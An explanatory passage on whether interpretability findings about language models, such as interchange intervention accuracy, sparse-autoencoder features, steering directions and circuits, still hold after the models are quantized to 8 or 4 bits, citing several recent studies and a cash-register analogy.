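Suppose we think a cash register totals three prices by adding the first two, storing the subtotal and then adding the third. We can test this by running it on the base prices 1, 2 and 3, but replacing the stored subtotal with the one from a run on the source prices 10, 20 and 30. If we are right, the source subtotal is 30, and the register prints 30 + 3 = 33. A register that adds the last two prices first would have stored 50, and would print 1 + 50 = 51. Both registers print correct totals in normal use, but the swap shows that they follow different steps.

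Now suppose the register works as we thought but rounds to BF16. We insert subtotals of 2, 20 and 300 into runs where the last price is 1 or 2. The description predicts totals of 3, 4, 21, 22, 301 and 302. BF16 cannot represent 301, so the register gives 300, and five of the six predictions (83 per cent) are correct. All six would be correct in FP16 or FP32, or in BF16 if we used only small prices or accepted an error of 1. The result still depends on the inputs, the machine and the tolerance, but it measures how well the description fits instead of giving a yes or no.

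To apply this to a language model, researchers could test one explanation on the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions. If it predicted the effects of swaps equally well in all three, it would not depend on the number format over that range, even if the wording of the outputs changed. If its accuracy fell sharply at 4 bits, a complete explanation would have to mention the format. Researchers should read the internal values from the same place in each version, because a network's subtotals are not labelled, and a new, very flexible search in each version might find a match even for a wrong explanation.

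### Whether findings about one version hold for another

Comparisons of interchange intervention accuracy across number formats are hard to find. Most available evidence concerns simpler findings about a network's internal values, and it is mixed.

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, tested whether features found with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) survive quantization. An SAE is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few items from a large collection of features, many of which people can interpret. Duan ran the 16-bit and quantized models on the same text and used an SAE trained on the full-precision model to measure each feature in both. A feature "survived" if its values in the two models had a correlation above 0.9.

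| Bits per weight | Pythia-70M: features that survived | Gemma-2-2B: features that survived | Gemma-2-2B: change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3 per cent | 99.1 per cent | +2.6 per cent |
| 7 | 86.3 per cent | 81.3 per cent | −5.6 per cent |
| 6 | 62.4 per cent | 51.3 per cent | +4.0 per cent |
| 5 | 38.0 per cent | 27.7 per cent | +17.7 per cent |
| 4 | 14.5 per cent | 12.4 per cent | +46.1 per cent |

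At 6 bits, nearly half of Gemma's features fell below the threshold while perplexity rose only slightly, so testing only the output would have missed the change. But the figures depend on the threshold: with a cut-off of 0.8, the share of Pythia features that survived at 6 bits rises from 62 to 80 per cent. Gemma's perplexity before quantization was also unusually high, at 459 by this method and 46 by another, so small changes in perplexity are a poor guide to whether the model's behaviour stayed the same. Duan used simple rounding with one step size for each row of weights, which is coarser than many practical methods. The study did not test whether the changed features still had the same effects on the output.

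Directions in a network's activations seem more stable than single features. Researchers find such a direction by subtracting the average activations for one kind of text from those for another, and they can steer the model by adding the direction to its activations as it runs. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) extracted such directions separately from the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The cosine similarity with the 16-bit direction (1 means identical) was 0.989 to 0.998 at 8 bits and 0.945 to 0.990 at 4 bits.

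The higher stability may come partly from averaging, since errors that differ from one text to the next tend to cancel out. The quantization methods also differed from Duan's. A stable direction does not mean that the model's abilities are intact, since Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 54.5 to 36.5 per cent at 4 bits even without steering.

Bhandari and Wade did not apply the 16-bit directions to the quantized models. *One Vector or Many?* (Makarov, 2026) reports a test of this kind on two models with about 2 billion weights, using a more complex set of adjustments to reduce toxic text. On the 4-bit models, adjustments fitted at full precision worked about as well as those refitted after quantization. The uncertainty in this result allows for a loss of up to 14 per cent of the toxicity that a simple steering direction leaves.

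In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) also found no drastic change in neurons. The share of "dead" neurons, which stay at or near zero on every text in a dataset, was between 23.3 and 23.5 per cent in the first layer of OPT-6.7B at 4, 8 and 16 bits. The number of neurons that contributed strongly to predictions varied more, falling from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral-7B at 4 bits and rising from 966 to 1,104 in Phi-2. However, similar counts do not show that the same neurons serve the same functions.

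Low precision can interfere with the method used to find circuits, the small sets of components that carry out a task. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PAHQ*, used a method that replaces one connection's activation at a time and removes the connection if the output barely changes. When they ran GPT-2 entirely in 8 bits, the method became much worse at identifying the connections of a known circuit. Their 8-bit format has three fraction bits, so its numbers between 16 and 32 are 2 apart, and adding 0.9 to 16 still gives 16. Keeping only the component under test in FP32, with the other attention heads in 8 bits, largely solved the problem. This suggests that the measurement failed, and does not show that the circuit itself changed.

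*CircuitKIT* (2026) tested whether a good account of a circuit helps predict which components quantization should leave at higher precision. It compared nine ways of choosing those components in two models. Retained performance correlated only weakly (0.23) with how well a circuit predicted the effects of swapping activations. The correlation was stronger (0.73) for predicting the effects of setting activations to zero, though nine cases are few. Interchange interventions also swap activations, so high accuracy on them at 16 bits may not be enough to predict how well a circuit will tolerate quantization.

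Masud and Shefa's experiment gives another reason for caution. Training had added a direction to the activations of the panda-preferring models, and this direction kept more than 93 per cent of its strength both under 4-bit HQQ and under random noise of the same size. Yet HQQ strengthened the preference, while the noise weakened it by 1 to 22 percentage points. Someone who looked only for the direction could not have told which way the behaviour had moved. In image recognition, *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026) similarly reports that stable accuracy after quantization does not guarantee stable explanations of the classifier's decisions.

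There is too little evidence for a general answer. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) describes research on the internal workings of quantized models as preliminary and fragmented, and the language models in these comparisons had at most about 9 billion weights. Most findings seem to hold at 8 bits, but at 4 bits some directions transfer well while many individual features do not.
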